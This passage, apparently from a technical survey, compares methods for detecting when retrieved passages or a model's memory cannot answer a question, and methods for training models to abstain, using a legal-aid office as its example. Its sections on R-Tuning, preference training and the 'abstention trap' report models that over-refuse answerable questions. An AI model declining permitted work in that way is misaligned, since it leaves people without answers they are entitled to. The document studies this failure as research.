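Chen and colleagues designed RINSE to do the same job on one graphics card. It adds up three signals because a measure that catches one kind of gap in the passages often misses another.

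The content signal identifies parts of the question that no passage covers. RINSE splits the question into overlapping four-token pieces and finds the best match for each piece among the passages. It compares words, giving rare words more weight, and also uses a small model to score relevance. If a caseworker asks how long a tenant has to send a notice and whether email is allowed, and no passage mentions email, the email part of the question is left unmatched.

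The span signal measures whether the passages contain text that could be an answer. A 125-million-parameter model, trained on public questions, some with answers in the accompanying text and some without, compares its best candidate phrase with the option "no answer". A page about drafting a repair notice might cover every word of the question about deadlines and still not give a length of time.

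The cross-passage signal is for answers that depend on several passages together. For example, one page might set the deadline "as in Schedule 2" and another might reproduce the schedule. A model with 1.5 billion parameters processes the question and the five most relevant passages, and RINSE measures how closely the model's internal state resembles the states that sufficient passages produced in training. This step is fast because the model doesn't generate any text.

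More passages tend to raise all three signals whether or not they help, so RINSE corrects for the number. It then puts the signals on a common scale and adds them with equal weights:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{r} \frac{h_r - c_r - \mu_r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $h_r$ is the raw value of signal $r$, $c_r$ is the correction for the number of passages, and $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the corrected signal's average and standard deviation in training. If the three terms are +1.2, −0.3 and +0.8, the score is 1.7.

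RINSE scored the sufficient passages above the insufficient ones in an average of 83.7% of pairs across six datasets that the team had audited for shortcuts. GPT-6 Luna, which answered Joren and colleagues' sufficiency question directly, reached 78.4%, and the best earlier method reached 74.6%.

RINSE's higher score doesn't show that it judges sufficiency better than GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6 Luna gave only yes-or-no labels, so it often gave both sides of a pair the same label, and each tie counted as half a success. Ties made up 26% to 57% of pairs, depending on the dataset. If the average was 40%, GPT-6 Luna's score of 78.4% means that it ordered 58.4% of pairs correctly and only 1.6% the wrong way round, whereas RINSE got about 16% wrong. Unlike GPT-6 Luna, RINSE gives a graded score, which lets an office move the cut-off. It takes a median of 36.5 milliseconds per question and doesn't send any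 text outside the office. Large sets of passages can take much longer, and the slowest 5% of questions took over 600 milliseconds.

RINSE scored lowest on SQuAD 2.0, at 68.4%, compared with 79.9% for GPT-6 Luna. The unanswerable questions there reuse the passage's vocabulary, as the caseworker's question does, so the content signal helps little. The fixed sum can also lower RINSE's accuracy. On *NeoQA*'s invented news, the content signal alone scored 79.9% but the full sum scored 77.3%, because the articles still contained plausible phrases after the needed fact was gone and the span signal's accuracy was close to chance.

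Chen and colleagues also tested RINSE on real search results, using 3,149 pairs in which one search had found all the needed passages and the other had not. RINSE averaged 81.3%, and GPT-6 Luna averaged 80.0%.

Deciding about one question alone is harder than ranking two versions of the same question, because it requires a cut-off that works across all questions. When the team put RINSE in front of the 12 small models they had tested, the share of questions answered despite insufficient passages fell from 63.6% to 51.1%. The share answered with sufficient passages also fell, from 86.1% to 78.3%.

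Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the share of questions that lack a source. Suppose 20 of every 100 questions lack one, every answer to them is wrong, and every answer with sufficient passages is right. RINSE would then prevent 2.5 wrong answers and lose 6.2 right ones. With one point for a right answer and a penalty of $k$ for a wrong one, RINSE would raise the total score only if $k$ were above about 2.5. If half of the questions lacked a source, $k$ would only need to be above about 0.6.

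### CERTIFY, a search for each required fact

A caseworker can't tell from a single score what is missing. *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (Zhang and Sun, 2026) presents CERTIFY, a system that lists the facts a question requires and answers only after finding all of them. If someone asks which of two films, *Harbour Lights* or *The Long Frost*, came out first, the system needs to find both release dates before it answers.

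1. A language model splits the question into requirements without looking at any passages: the release date of *Harbour Lights*, the release date of *The Long Frost*, and a comparison of the two.
2. CERTIFY searches for each date separately. The model reads each passage and judges whether it states the date in question. If no passage does, CERTIFY retrieves more, up to a set limit.
3. It checks that each passage is about the right film. A passage passes if every word of its title appears in the requirement. Otherwise the model looks again at whether the date belongs to exactly the film named. This step is meant to catch a page about a remake or a novel with a similar name.
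4. CERTIFY applies its rules to the accepted facts. The rule here is that both dates together yield the answer. If both are present, CERTIFY discards any passage it doesn't need and passes the rest to the model that writes the reply. If only the first date is present, it abstains and names the release date of *The Long Frost* as missing.

For longer questions, CERTIFY repeats step 4, adding every fact whose requirements it has met, until nothing new follows. Logicians call the result a Horn closure. The rule has to record that both dates are needed. A diagram with one arrow from each date to the answer would look the same if either date were enough, so a program relying on it could answer after finding only one. When one fact depends on another, as in "When did the director's mother die?", CERTIFY finds the mother's name first and uses it in the next search.

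Zhang and Sun tested CERTIFY on questions, each paired with a twin whose key passages had been deleted from the corpus. A decision counted as correct if CERTIFY answered the original correctly or abstained on the twin, so declining everything would score 50%. With Qwen3-8B, it scored 78.7% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 60.4% on MuSiQue. It answered only 8.2% and 7.6% of the twins, respectively.

CERTIFY scores lower on MuSiQue because it abstains too often. It answered about 38% of the answerable questions there and got 28.4% of all answerable questions right. Search-R1, a model trained to search repeatedly, got 45.7% right but also answered 81.5% of the twins. If a wrong answer is no worse than an abstention on an answerable question, CERTIFY becomes the better choice once 19% of questions lack a source. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, where CERTIFY gets almost as many answers right as Search-R1, that threshold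 is 1%.

Most of the benefit seems to come from splitting the question and checking each fact, since a language model given the same table of accepted facts decided almost as well as the formal rules, scoring 75.8% and 61.0%. A simpler combination, in which Search-R1 found the passages and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether they were sufficient, also matched CERTIFY overall. CERTIFY made 17 to 22 model calls per question, compared with about four for Search-R1 alone.

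CERTIFY can also identify which required fact is missing. When Zhang and Sun could trace which fact a twin had lost, CERTIFY identified the right one in 87.6% of cases, compared with 48.2% for a random choice among the requirements. Discarding surplus passages improved the final answers too. The model answered 80.0% of questions correctly from the selected passages, but only 56.7% when given everything the search had found.

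### What CERTIFY's guarantee assumes

Zhang and Sun prove that CERTIFY answers only when the passages state every required fact, and that it won't abstain for lack of evidence when they do. The proof assumes that the search finds all the needed passages, the list of requirements is correct, and the model correctly judges what each passage states. Even then, CERTIFY can abstain if its check on names rejects a good passage, and the proof doesn't guarantee that the passages are true.

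The search found all the needed passages for 95.1% of questions on 2WikiMultiHopQA but only 52.8% on MuSiQue. In an audit of passages whose titles had passed the name check, the model's judgment was correct for 96.7% of passages on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 84.7% on MuSiQue. Errors add up when a question needs several facts. If errors were independent, two judgments with 84.7% accuracy would both be right only 72% of the time.

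The assumption about the search doesn't matter for a missing-source question, because no search can find a document that isn't there. If the list of requirements is correct, CERTIFY gives an unsupported answer only when it accepts a passage that doesn't state the needed fact. In the audit, this error was the main cause of unsupported answers, occurring in 52% to 77% of the twins CERTIFY answered, depending on the dataset.

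Similar names make this much harder in a large collection. CERTIFY, using the same model on 21 million Wikipedia passages, scored between 50.0% and 63.7% across three datasets, even after the name check added 4 to 13 points. An office whose files contain many tenants with the same surname would need a more specific identifier, such as a case number.

CERTIFY also works only for questions that it can turn into a list of single facts. Answering "How did the court treat late notices in this year's unreported orders?" requires every order, and the system can't tell from the question how many there were. If the corpus held two of the three orders, the system could find support for an answer without detecting that the third was missing. The office would have to supply the court's list of orders as one of the requirements.

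### Speed, labels and typical failures

The office can run a score test on every question, since the test takes very little computation, and then run a sufficiency judge on the questions that pass. Searching for each fact separately makes sense mainly when a question combines several facts and the caseworker needs to know which one is missing. The table separates labels for training or reference from the tests an office should run on its own questions before choosing a cut-off.

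| Detector | Added time or cost per question | Labels needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodness-of-fit test | Almost none | Reference questions that the corpus can answer, which a model can write | Passes a question whose topic is present but whose answer is missing |
| Gap between scores | Almost none | None | Flags a fact that several passages repeat |
| Bacellar's logistic formula | Under 1 ms | About 500 questions with known correct passages | Relies on cues such as question length that may mean something else in another office |
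| Goswami's graph measure | One sum over stored connections | None | Misleads when connections don't reflect support for the same answer |
| Large model as sufficiency judge | One model call | None, or marked answers if combined with confidence | Accepts passages that are outdated or wrong |
| RINSE | 36.5 ms at the median on one graphics card | 13,600 training examples, all from public datasets | Confuses passages that share the question's wording with passages that answer it |
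| CERTIFY | 17 to 22 model calls | None for training; Zhang and Sun used 200 questions per dataset to choose settings | Accepts a fact about a similarly named person or thing |

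## Detecting a gap from the model itself

Other detectors estimate whether the model has learned the answer to a question by measuring how it responds. Checks on the retrieved passages can't show whether the model has learned a fact that the passages lack.

### Why rare facts are the hard case

A model that has learned the rules of arithmetic can add two numbers it never saw together. Arbitrary facts, such as which judge heard a particular tenant's claim, don't follow from rules and have to come from a document. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model must get some arbitrary facts wrong if it is calibrated, meaning that the statements it generates with a given probability occur, on average, that often in real text.

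New text always contains some facts that no training document stated, so a calibrated model has to reserve some probability for facts it never saw. It can't separate the true ones from the false ones, and plausible falsehoods are far more numerous, so nearly all of the reserved probability goes to falsehoods. The Good-Turing ratio, used earlier for unseen types of question, estimates how much probability that is. For at least 99% of training sets,

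$$\text{error rate} \ge \frac{N_1}{n} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300 \times \text{true facts}}{\text{possible falsehoods}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training documents, each stating at most one fact, and $N_1$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once.

Suppose a million documents each state which judge heard which claim, and 200,000 of those facts appear once, so that $N_1/n = 0.20$. If miscalibration is 0.05 and there are a million true facts and a trillion plausible false ones, the bound is

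$$0.20 - 0.05 - 0.0003 - 0.007 \approx 0.14.$$

At least 14% of the statements of this kind that the model generates would be false, even if every training document were accurate.

The bound applies to text generated without a prompt, and developers can reduce the error rate below it with further training that makes the model less calibrated. The bound also doesn't explain why a model would invent published references, since Kalai and Vempala expect those to appear many times in the training data, while the caseworker's orders never appear there. A model that writes convincingly about housing courts can produce a false order as easily as a true one, but it might still be able to recognize that it usually gets such questions wrong.

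### Stated confidence

The simplest signal is the number a model gives when asked how likely its answer is to be right. Developers who can see token probabilities can instead use the probability the model gave to the option it chose. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) collects both numbers on medical questions from which the researchers had removed the correct option.

A model's stated confidence is informative for public facts. *When to Trust Context* (2025) compared it with how consistently models such as GPT-4o recalled each fact over repeated attempts. When stated confidence was 0.95 or higher, the model reliably recalled more than 95% of the facts.

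Missing information seems to lower a model's stated confidence too little. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), leaving out medical information reduced stated confidence by about 4.8 points, and conflicting information didn't reduce it significantly. *Identity or Evidence?* (2026) tested an agent on life-science tasks under several conditions. The agent's accuracy varied by 63 points between conditions, but its average confidence varied by only 12. A confidence cut-off chosen under one condition could easily be wrong under another.

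Asking a model for its confidence after it has answered helps a little. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that confidence stated after answering was generally more accurate than confidence stated before, but the gain was smaller for factual recall than for mathematics. Ackerman (2025) tested whether models act on their own confidence, without using self-reports, and found increasingly strong evidence that frontier models released since early 2024 do.

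### A trained estimate of "I know this"

A developer can also train a model to predict whether it will answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues did this in 2022 in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, an early and influential study of the idea. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, extended it to questions whose evidence changes. Their method, SuffiCE, has four steps:

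1. The builder prepares several versions of each question, with all, some or none of the needed passages.
2. The model answers each version ten times, and the builder records the share of correct answers, $\hat{p}$.
3. A separate prompt asks the model to choose between answering now (A) and seeking more information (S). The probability of A, relative to A and S together, is its confidence $c$.
4. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss

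$$-\hat{p}\log c - (1-\hat{p})\log(1-c).$$

If the model got three of ten answers right, this loss is smallest at $c = 0.3$.

The researchers tested four models on clinical diagnosis and on MuSiQue, whose questions need several linked passages. Training with SuffiCE reduced the average squared gap between confidence and success by 20% to 60%. The test most relevant to the legal-aid office gave a model the first two of three linked passages and withheld the last. Before training, the model's confidence was 0.71, although it answered correctly only 6% of the time. Training lowered its confidence to 0.16.

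Even after training, high confidence is far from a guarantee that an answer is correct. When a model answered only the 10% of MuSiQue cases where its confidence was highest, 68.9% of its answers were correct, up from 55.2% before training. A version trained only on questions with complete evidence did worse on every measure, so an office using this method should include its questions with missing sources in the training data.

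This kind of estimate may measure how hard a question is for models in general more than what one model has learned. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on Kimi K2.6's success rates predicted Kimi's success at least as accurately as Kimi's own trained estimate. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues) reports a similar result on standard tests. Classifiers that read one model's internal states predicted its correctness no better than classifiers that read another model's. The researchers suspect this is because models tend to get the same questions right. An office could therefore use a small open model to predict when a commercial one will fail. But the result makes it less likely that such an estimate can detect a gap in one model's training data.

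### Agreement between repeated answers

A model that is guessing may give a different answer each time. The builder can run the same question $B$ more times and compute the share of new answers $r^b$ that match the original answer $r$:

$$C = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbf{1}[r^b = r]$$

If the assistant first answers "14 days" and three more runs give "14 days", "28 days" and "14 days", $C$ is 2/3.

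Repeating the question mainly measures uncertainty in the model that writes the answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi, 2026) also varies the search. At a random step, the method rewords the search query, tells the model to treat what it has found so far as unhelpful, or asks it to check its final answer. The resulting score separated correct from incorrect answers with an average AUROC of 0.82 across five systems that alternate between searching and reasoning. It needed about three extra runs, compared with ten for the other methods.

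Matching answers word for word would count "14 days" and "two weeks" as a disagreement. Semantic entropy, introduced by Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar in 2023, avoids this by grouping answers with the same meaning. A second model checks whether each of two answers implies the other, and if so they belong in one group. The entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p(c)\ln p(c),$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$. (The full version weights answers by the probabilities the model gave them.) Suppose six of ten answers mean 14 days, three mean 28 days and one means seven days. Then $H$ is about 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

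Both measures miss a guess that the model repeats. A model that has never seen the office handbook may guess "14 days" every time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues acknowledged in a 2024 *Nature* paper that semantic entropy does not detect consistent mistakes.

### Features that respond to familiar names

Researchers can sometimes find a pattern of activity inside a model, called a feature, that corresponds to a particular concept. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced such features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline to answer were active by default, and features for familiar names suppressed them. The model therefore declined to answer a question about an unknown person.

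The same mechanism can cause a model to confabulate when the name is familiar but the fact is not. When asked to name a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) also warns that a name's fame doesn't imply that a model knows a given fact about it. In that study, the fame of the people and things in a question did not explain how confident the models were or whether they resisted misleading text.

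### Reading the gap from one hidden layer

As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every token. A probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers. The August 2026 study *Knowing Before Answering* trained probes on 16 models with 90 million to 32 billion parameters. Each probe read one layer at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and predicted whether the five documents were sufficient, insufficient or contradictory.

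The researchers made three versions of each of 2,391 public questions, one for each label, and replaced the names with invented ones so that memory wouldn't help. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Model | Accuracy of the best instruction | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1-Tiny-90M | 35% | 69% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34% | 91% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 80% | 89% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct | 67% | 90% |
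| gpt-oss-20b | 82% | 82% |

The informative layers were mostly in the middle of the network. A classifier trained on the prompt's words scored only 36%, so the probes were not relying on simple differences in vocabulary.

Many of these models therefore carried information about the gap that their replies didn't reflect. The small models and those without instruction training tended to answer every question, while larger instruction-tuned models tended to decline too often. Averaged over four prompts, OLMo-3.1-32B recognized 97% of the insufficient sets but only 41% of the sufficient ones, compared with 93% and 86% for its probe. Copying a hidden state from one type of example into another often changed the generated text, which suggests that the model uses at least some of this information.

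Part of the contrast comes from the choice of models. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, had no instruction training, so it is unsurprising that it failed to refuse when instructed to. On gpt-oss-20b, the only reasoning model in the study, the probe did no better than the best instruction. But the same pattern appears in instruction-tuned models that interpret video frames. *EvOrderBench* (2026) asked six such models which of two actions came first. Even when they correctly reported that the frames established only one of the actions, five of the six still gave an order in 69% to 100% of cases.

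Probes also depend on the prompt format they were trained on. A probe trained on prompts with five documents fell from 84% to 68% accuracy on Llama-3.2-3B when the prompt contained 20. On RAGTruth, a set of more natural examples with only two labels, four probes reached 84% to 92% accuracy. But their macro-F1, which gives the rare label as much weight as the common one, was only 0.63 to 0.65, so they were probably much better at recognizing the common label. An office would need to retrain a probe on its own documents, which requires a model whose hidden states it can read. That rules out most commercial services.

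### SABER, with separate checks on memory and passages

A probe on the passages can't show whether the model would do better from memory. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Abstain?*, estimate the two separately with a system called SABER:

1. SABER reads a hidden state produced by the question alone.
2. The model reasons its way to an answer three times from memory and three times from the retrieved passage.
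3. The model evaluates each piece of reasoning, and SABER averages the hidden states from that step for each source.
4. Two small classifiers estimate the probability that the memory answer is right and the probability that the passage answer is right.
5. SABER returns the answer with the higher probability, or abstains if both are below a threshold, normally 0.5.

The researchers trained the classifiers on questions with known answers and left the language models unchanged. The table compares SABER with the best prompting method they tested, which asked the model to weigh its own knowledge against the passage and let it answer "I don't know".

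| Model | SABER's answer rate | SABER's risk | Prompt's answer rate | Prompt's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.0% | 16.2% | 59.8% | 28.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 58.5% | 12.9% | 81.6% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.6% | 17.2% | 70.7% | 41.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 60.0% | 17.0% | 73.0% | 44.8% |

At a penalty of 4, SABER beats constant refusal with all four models, and the prompt beats it with none. But SABER had the advantage of training examples from the same datasets, and these models are small and old. SABER also needs six rounds of reasoning for each question.

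The hidden state from the question alone was useful, but much weaker than the states recorded after the model had reasoned. This difference matters in a closed domain, where a question may look ordinary until the model tries to answer it. For unreported orders, the memory estimate should always be low. SABER is unlikely to learn this unless its training data include questions about private records.

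### Familiar courts and unfamiliar orders

The caseworker's question mentions a court, repair notices and a kind of dispute that the model has seen many times. Only the judge's decisions are new to it. A familiarity signal may therefore correctly indicate that the model knows the subject, but lead it to answer a question about a document it has never seen.

*Identity or Evidence?* provides some evidence that names can mislead in this way, because the agent was particularly overconfident when the researchers gave it false identities for the things it was analyzing. In *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale reports a related problem in science and mathematics, where models based their confidence on solutions they had memorized and overestimated their ability to solve similar problems.

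*Beyond Answer Confidence* (Shankaranarayana, Runje and Jannink, 2026) audited the self-knowledge of Jev, one of the decision models in the legal test. Demir cites the audit as showing that Jev's confidence can remain high when the input contains nothing relevant to the answer. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) reports a similar result for another decision model. Given only boilerplate, that model had an average confidence of 0.57 and chose the same answer to a sentiment question in 90.7% of cases. Two versions with further training averaged 0.67 and 0.83, close to their confidence when the evidence was present.

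The label "confidence" can mislead. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, audited seven open decision models and found that the reported score is only the highest probability, rescaled, with no separate estimate of whether the evidence was adequate.

A model can also get better at detecting missing evidence without becoming less confident in its wrong answers. *SanSi* (2026) describes a decision model that processes its input several times. The repeated passes raised its AUROC for detecting removed evidence from 0.835 to 0.935. Over the same passes, its average confidence in wrong answers to ordinary questions rose from 0.567 to 0.660.

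The office can test for this problem with questions about published decisions of the local court, its unreported orders and a court that doesn't exist. Suppose a signal averages 85%, 80% and 25% on these three groups. It separates real courts from invented ones but barely separates known decisions from unknown ones, so it is measuring familiarity. The office should choose its cut-off using only the first two groups.

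### Checking the training data

When a developer publishes its training data, a builder can search it. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for its OLMo models, for example, and tools such as infini-gram count how often an exact phrase appears in collections of that size. A match shows that the text was in the data, but not that the model can recall it. Failing to find a match is weaker evidence that the fact is missing, because a summary or translation may state it in other words. The search should include case numbers, names and dates as well as whole sentences.

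Counting facts that appear once also gives an estimate of the bound from the start of this section. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that such simple statistics can indicate a model's error rate if the model is well calibrated enough. They can't identify which answers are wrong.

When a model's training data is not public, researchers use membership inference, which tries to determine from the model's behavior whether a particular text was in that data. Most methods measure how predictable the text is to the model. But a court order made of standard phrases is predictable even if it was not in the training data, and a text that appeared there once may leave no measurable trace. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that the methods they tested barely beat random guessing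 in most settings. Some apparent successes came from comparing older texts with newer ones, which differ in dates and vocabulary regardless of what the model was trained on.

Reproducing a long, distinctive passage word for word is much stronger evidence that the model saw it, but failure to reproduce it proves little. Demir likewise acknowledges that removing names and citations from the legal test could not rule out that the models had seen the original passages.

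Membership inference also requires the text being tested. An office that has an unreported order can add it to the corpus, which is more useful than estimating whether the model once saw it. Without the order, the office has to judge whether the model saw it from when the court issued it and who could read it.

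## Training a model to decline

None of the detectors described so far changes the model that writes the answer. An office that runs an open-weight model can also train it on questions where declining is the right response. Training takes more work than writing a prompt, and several of the methods below have produced models that decline almost everything. The office has to choose the examples, decide the right response to each, and choose a training signal that rewards that response.

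### Which examples to include

A model trained only on answerable questions learns to answer unanswerable ones too. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026) trained a small add-on to store facts from a user's past conversations, with no examples of topics the user had never raised. When asked about such a topic, the model usually claimed they had discussed it and abstained only 8.7% of the time. A version that searched the conversations instead of using the add-on abstained 99% of the time. Part of that difference came from its prompt, which told it to say no if it found nothing relevant, but its abstention rate was still 45.7 points higher when both versions had that instruction.

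The unanswerable examples also have to resemble the answerable ones, or the model will learn the shortcuts that spoil missing-source tests. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu et al., 2026) runs several search tools on each question, so that the unhelpful passages range from nearly right to plainly off topic. In half of the examples, it makes sure the needed passage is present, substituting it for the lowest-ranked result if the search missed it. In the other half, it removes the needed passage and adds a distracting one. The number of passages is the same in both halves, so the model can't use it to tell which questions are answerable.

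Adding unanswerable questions to the training data without changing the reward has inconsistent results. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter search agents with the standard reward, 1 for a right response and 0 for anything else, and made 30% of the training questions unanswerable. An agent trained from scratch declined 52.2% of the test questions, while one that had first learned from 5,000 search transcripts by a stronger model declined 1.8%.

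The office should write its training examples from handbook pages it didn't use for its 200 test pairs. Otherwise, the test would partly measure what the model memorized in training.

### The right response when the model remembers

The model should give the answer if the passages contain it, and decline if it is in neither the passages nor the model's memory. Researchers disagree about what the model should do when its memory contains an answer that the passages don't support.

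| | Passages contain the answer | Passages lack the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Model remembers it** | Answer | Disputed |
| **Model doesn't remember it** | Answer | Decline |

In *ERA*, Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026) label the disputed case "answer". To test what a model remembers, they ask it each question several times without passages and check whether the share of correct answers exceeds a threshold. They then use GPT-4o to judge whether the passages contain the answer. In the bottom right cell, they treat even a correct answer as a bad response, so that training doesn't reward lucky guesses.

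In both right-hand cells, Zhao and colleagues want the model to say that the evidence is insufficient. The model may then add an answer from memory with a warning, but training does not reward that answer. This label suits an office with private records better because it matches the scoring rule, which penalizes remembered answers unless the reply identifies them as general knowledge.

Developers of general-purpose models may use a different labeling standard. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes an open model family, labels a question "I don't know" if public information can't reliably answer it. That label is right for a question about an unreported order when the model has no documents, but wrong once the office has put the order in the prompt.

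### Supervised refusal training

The oldest of these methods trains the model on written refusals. *R-Tuning* (2023) introduced it for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. In the version that later papers use for comparison, the builder finds the training questions that the model gets wrong, replaces their answers with "I don't know", and trains the model on the whole set. In the original study, the trained models were much more accurate on the questions they answered.

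Later comparisons found severe over-refusal. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with R-Tuning on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. On other questions from that set, abstentions rose from 6.0% to 56.8% and correct answers fell from 38.7% to 24.8%. On school science questions, which the model had not trained on, correct answers fell from 81.7% to 10.3%.

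One likely cause of excessive refusal is the share of refusals in the training data. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, suspect this because "I don't know" made up about 60% of their model's responses after R-Tuning, and further training didn't fix the problem. They suggest keeping refusals to 20% to 30% of the examples. The labels are also set before training starts, so they don't change as the model improves.

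Preference training, which shows the model a better and a worse response to each question, can also make a model decline questions that are answerable. Thakur and colleagues tested three models trained to abstain on their Minecraft questions. One of them, Trust-Align 3B, correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. The other two also abstained correctly more often and attempted fewer answerable questions. None of the three clearly achieved a better balance than the best of the models without this training.

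### Rewarding three outcomes

Reinforcement learning doesn't need written refusals. The model writes several responses to a question, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the better responses more likely. A common method called GRPO compares each reward $r_i$ with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

The result is the response's advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

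Suppose the model responds four times to a question about a court order, giving three wrong answers and abstaining once. A binary reward gives −1 to everything except a correct answer. A three-outcome reward gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

| Response | Binary reward | Advantage | Three-outcome reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three wrong answers | −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.58 |
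| The abstention | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1.73 |

The binary reward gives all four responses the same score, so the model learns nothing from the group. Under the three-outcome reward, the average is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so training strongly favors the abstention.

An abstention earns 0 under this reward, so training favors abstaining whenever the group's average is negative. This can happen even when the group includes a correct answer. For example, one correct answer, two wrong ones and an abstention average −0.25. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which uses this reward, is therefore too strict in describing any group with a correct answer as one that discourages abstention. If a wrong answer scores $-k$, the average is negative when fewer than $k/(k+1)$ of the answers given are correct, which is the familiar penalty threshold.

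Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions with retrieved web pages. Wrong answers on CRAG's test questions fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. Training with a binary reward instead raised correct answers to 60.3%, but the model almost never abstained, and 39.5% of its answers were wrong. Their method did not always increase correct answers. Averaged over four test sets with retrieval, Qwen2.5 7B's correct answers fell from 38.6% to 37.6%, although its wrong answers fell from 46.5% to 14.6%.

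The researchers also tried rewarding each abstention with 0.5 and concluded that 0 works best. That conclusion depends on their main score, which subtracts one point for each wrong answer. The reward of 0.5 gave 50.5% correct and 15.8% wrong answers, and it would score higher than a reward of 0 if the penalty for a wrong answer were above about 1.7 points.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, vary the penalty itself, in a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They first told 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that a wrong answer would cost up to 100 points. The models still typically abstained on less than 1% of mathematics, medical and science questions. The researchers then trained small models with penalties from 0 to 20. On difficult mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-4B gave these results:

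| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 88.6% | 11.4% | near 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

Of these three models, the one trained with a penalty of 1 scores highest when a wrong answer loses less than about 7 points. Above that, the most cautious model scores highest. A single model given the penalty in its prompt responded only weakly to it, so an office may have to retrain its model if it changes how heavily to penalize errors.

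Mohamadi and colleagues also pass each question the model declines to a less cautious model, which raises accuracy on logic puzzles. This would be harmful when the source a question needs is missing, because each new model would only be another chance to guess.

### Keeping the model from refusing everything

Too much reward for abstaining can make a model stop answering. In Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle experiment, a penalty of 20 produced a model that always abstained. Gao and colleagues explain how this can happen even with a penalty of 1. Early in training, most groups that mix abstentions with other responses contain no correct answer, so they push the model toward abstaining. Once every response in a group is an abstention, all the advantages are zero and the model can't learn to answer again. The researchers call this the abstention trap.

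KARL ties the reward to what the model can currently do. If any response in the group is correct, KARL treats the question as within the model's ability, and an abstention earns −1, the same as a wrong answer. If none is correct, an abstention earns +1. The first stage of training uses a plain accuracy reward on half of the questions, so that the model keeps trying to answer, and the second uses the KARL reward on all of them.

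The table shows Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions without retrieval. The last two columns give the penalty score per 100 questions.

| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Score, $k = 1$ | Score, $k = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 | −182.5 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8% | 56.8% | 18.4% | 6.4 | −48.8 |
| Accuracy reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 12.6 | −118.5 |
| TruthRL's reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 | −11.1 |
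| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 | −24.1 |

KARL is the only abstention training here that raised the share of correct answers above the starting point, but on TriviaQA, a set of easier general-knowledge questions, that share fell from 71.6% to 67.9%. When the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 1.5 points, the supposedly overcautious TruthRL reward does better than KARL on Natural Questions. At a penalty of 4, a model that refused every question would score higher than all five.

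A model can pass KARL's test of ability by guessing. Suppose it guesses a handbook deadline correctly one time in five. In a group of eight answers, at least one would be right 83% of the time, and KARL would then penalize abstaining even though four in five of the model's answers are wrong. An office should remove easily guessed questions from the training set, as it did from the test set.

Zhang and colleagues saw the same collapse in search agents. When they trained an agent from scratch with 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed 0.05 for declining, it declined 99.9% of questions. Their alternative, AWA-RL, first measures how often the model answers each training question correctly. If that share is $p$, the basic reward for declining is

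$$1 - p^{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is a "courage" setting. A second term lowers the reward when the agent is declining more often than expected and raises it when the agent declines too rarely.

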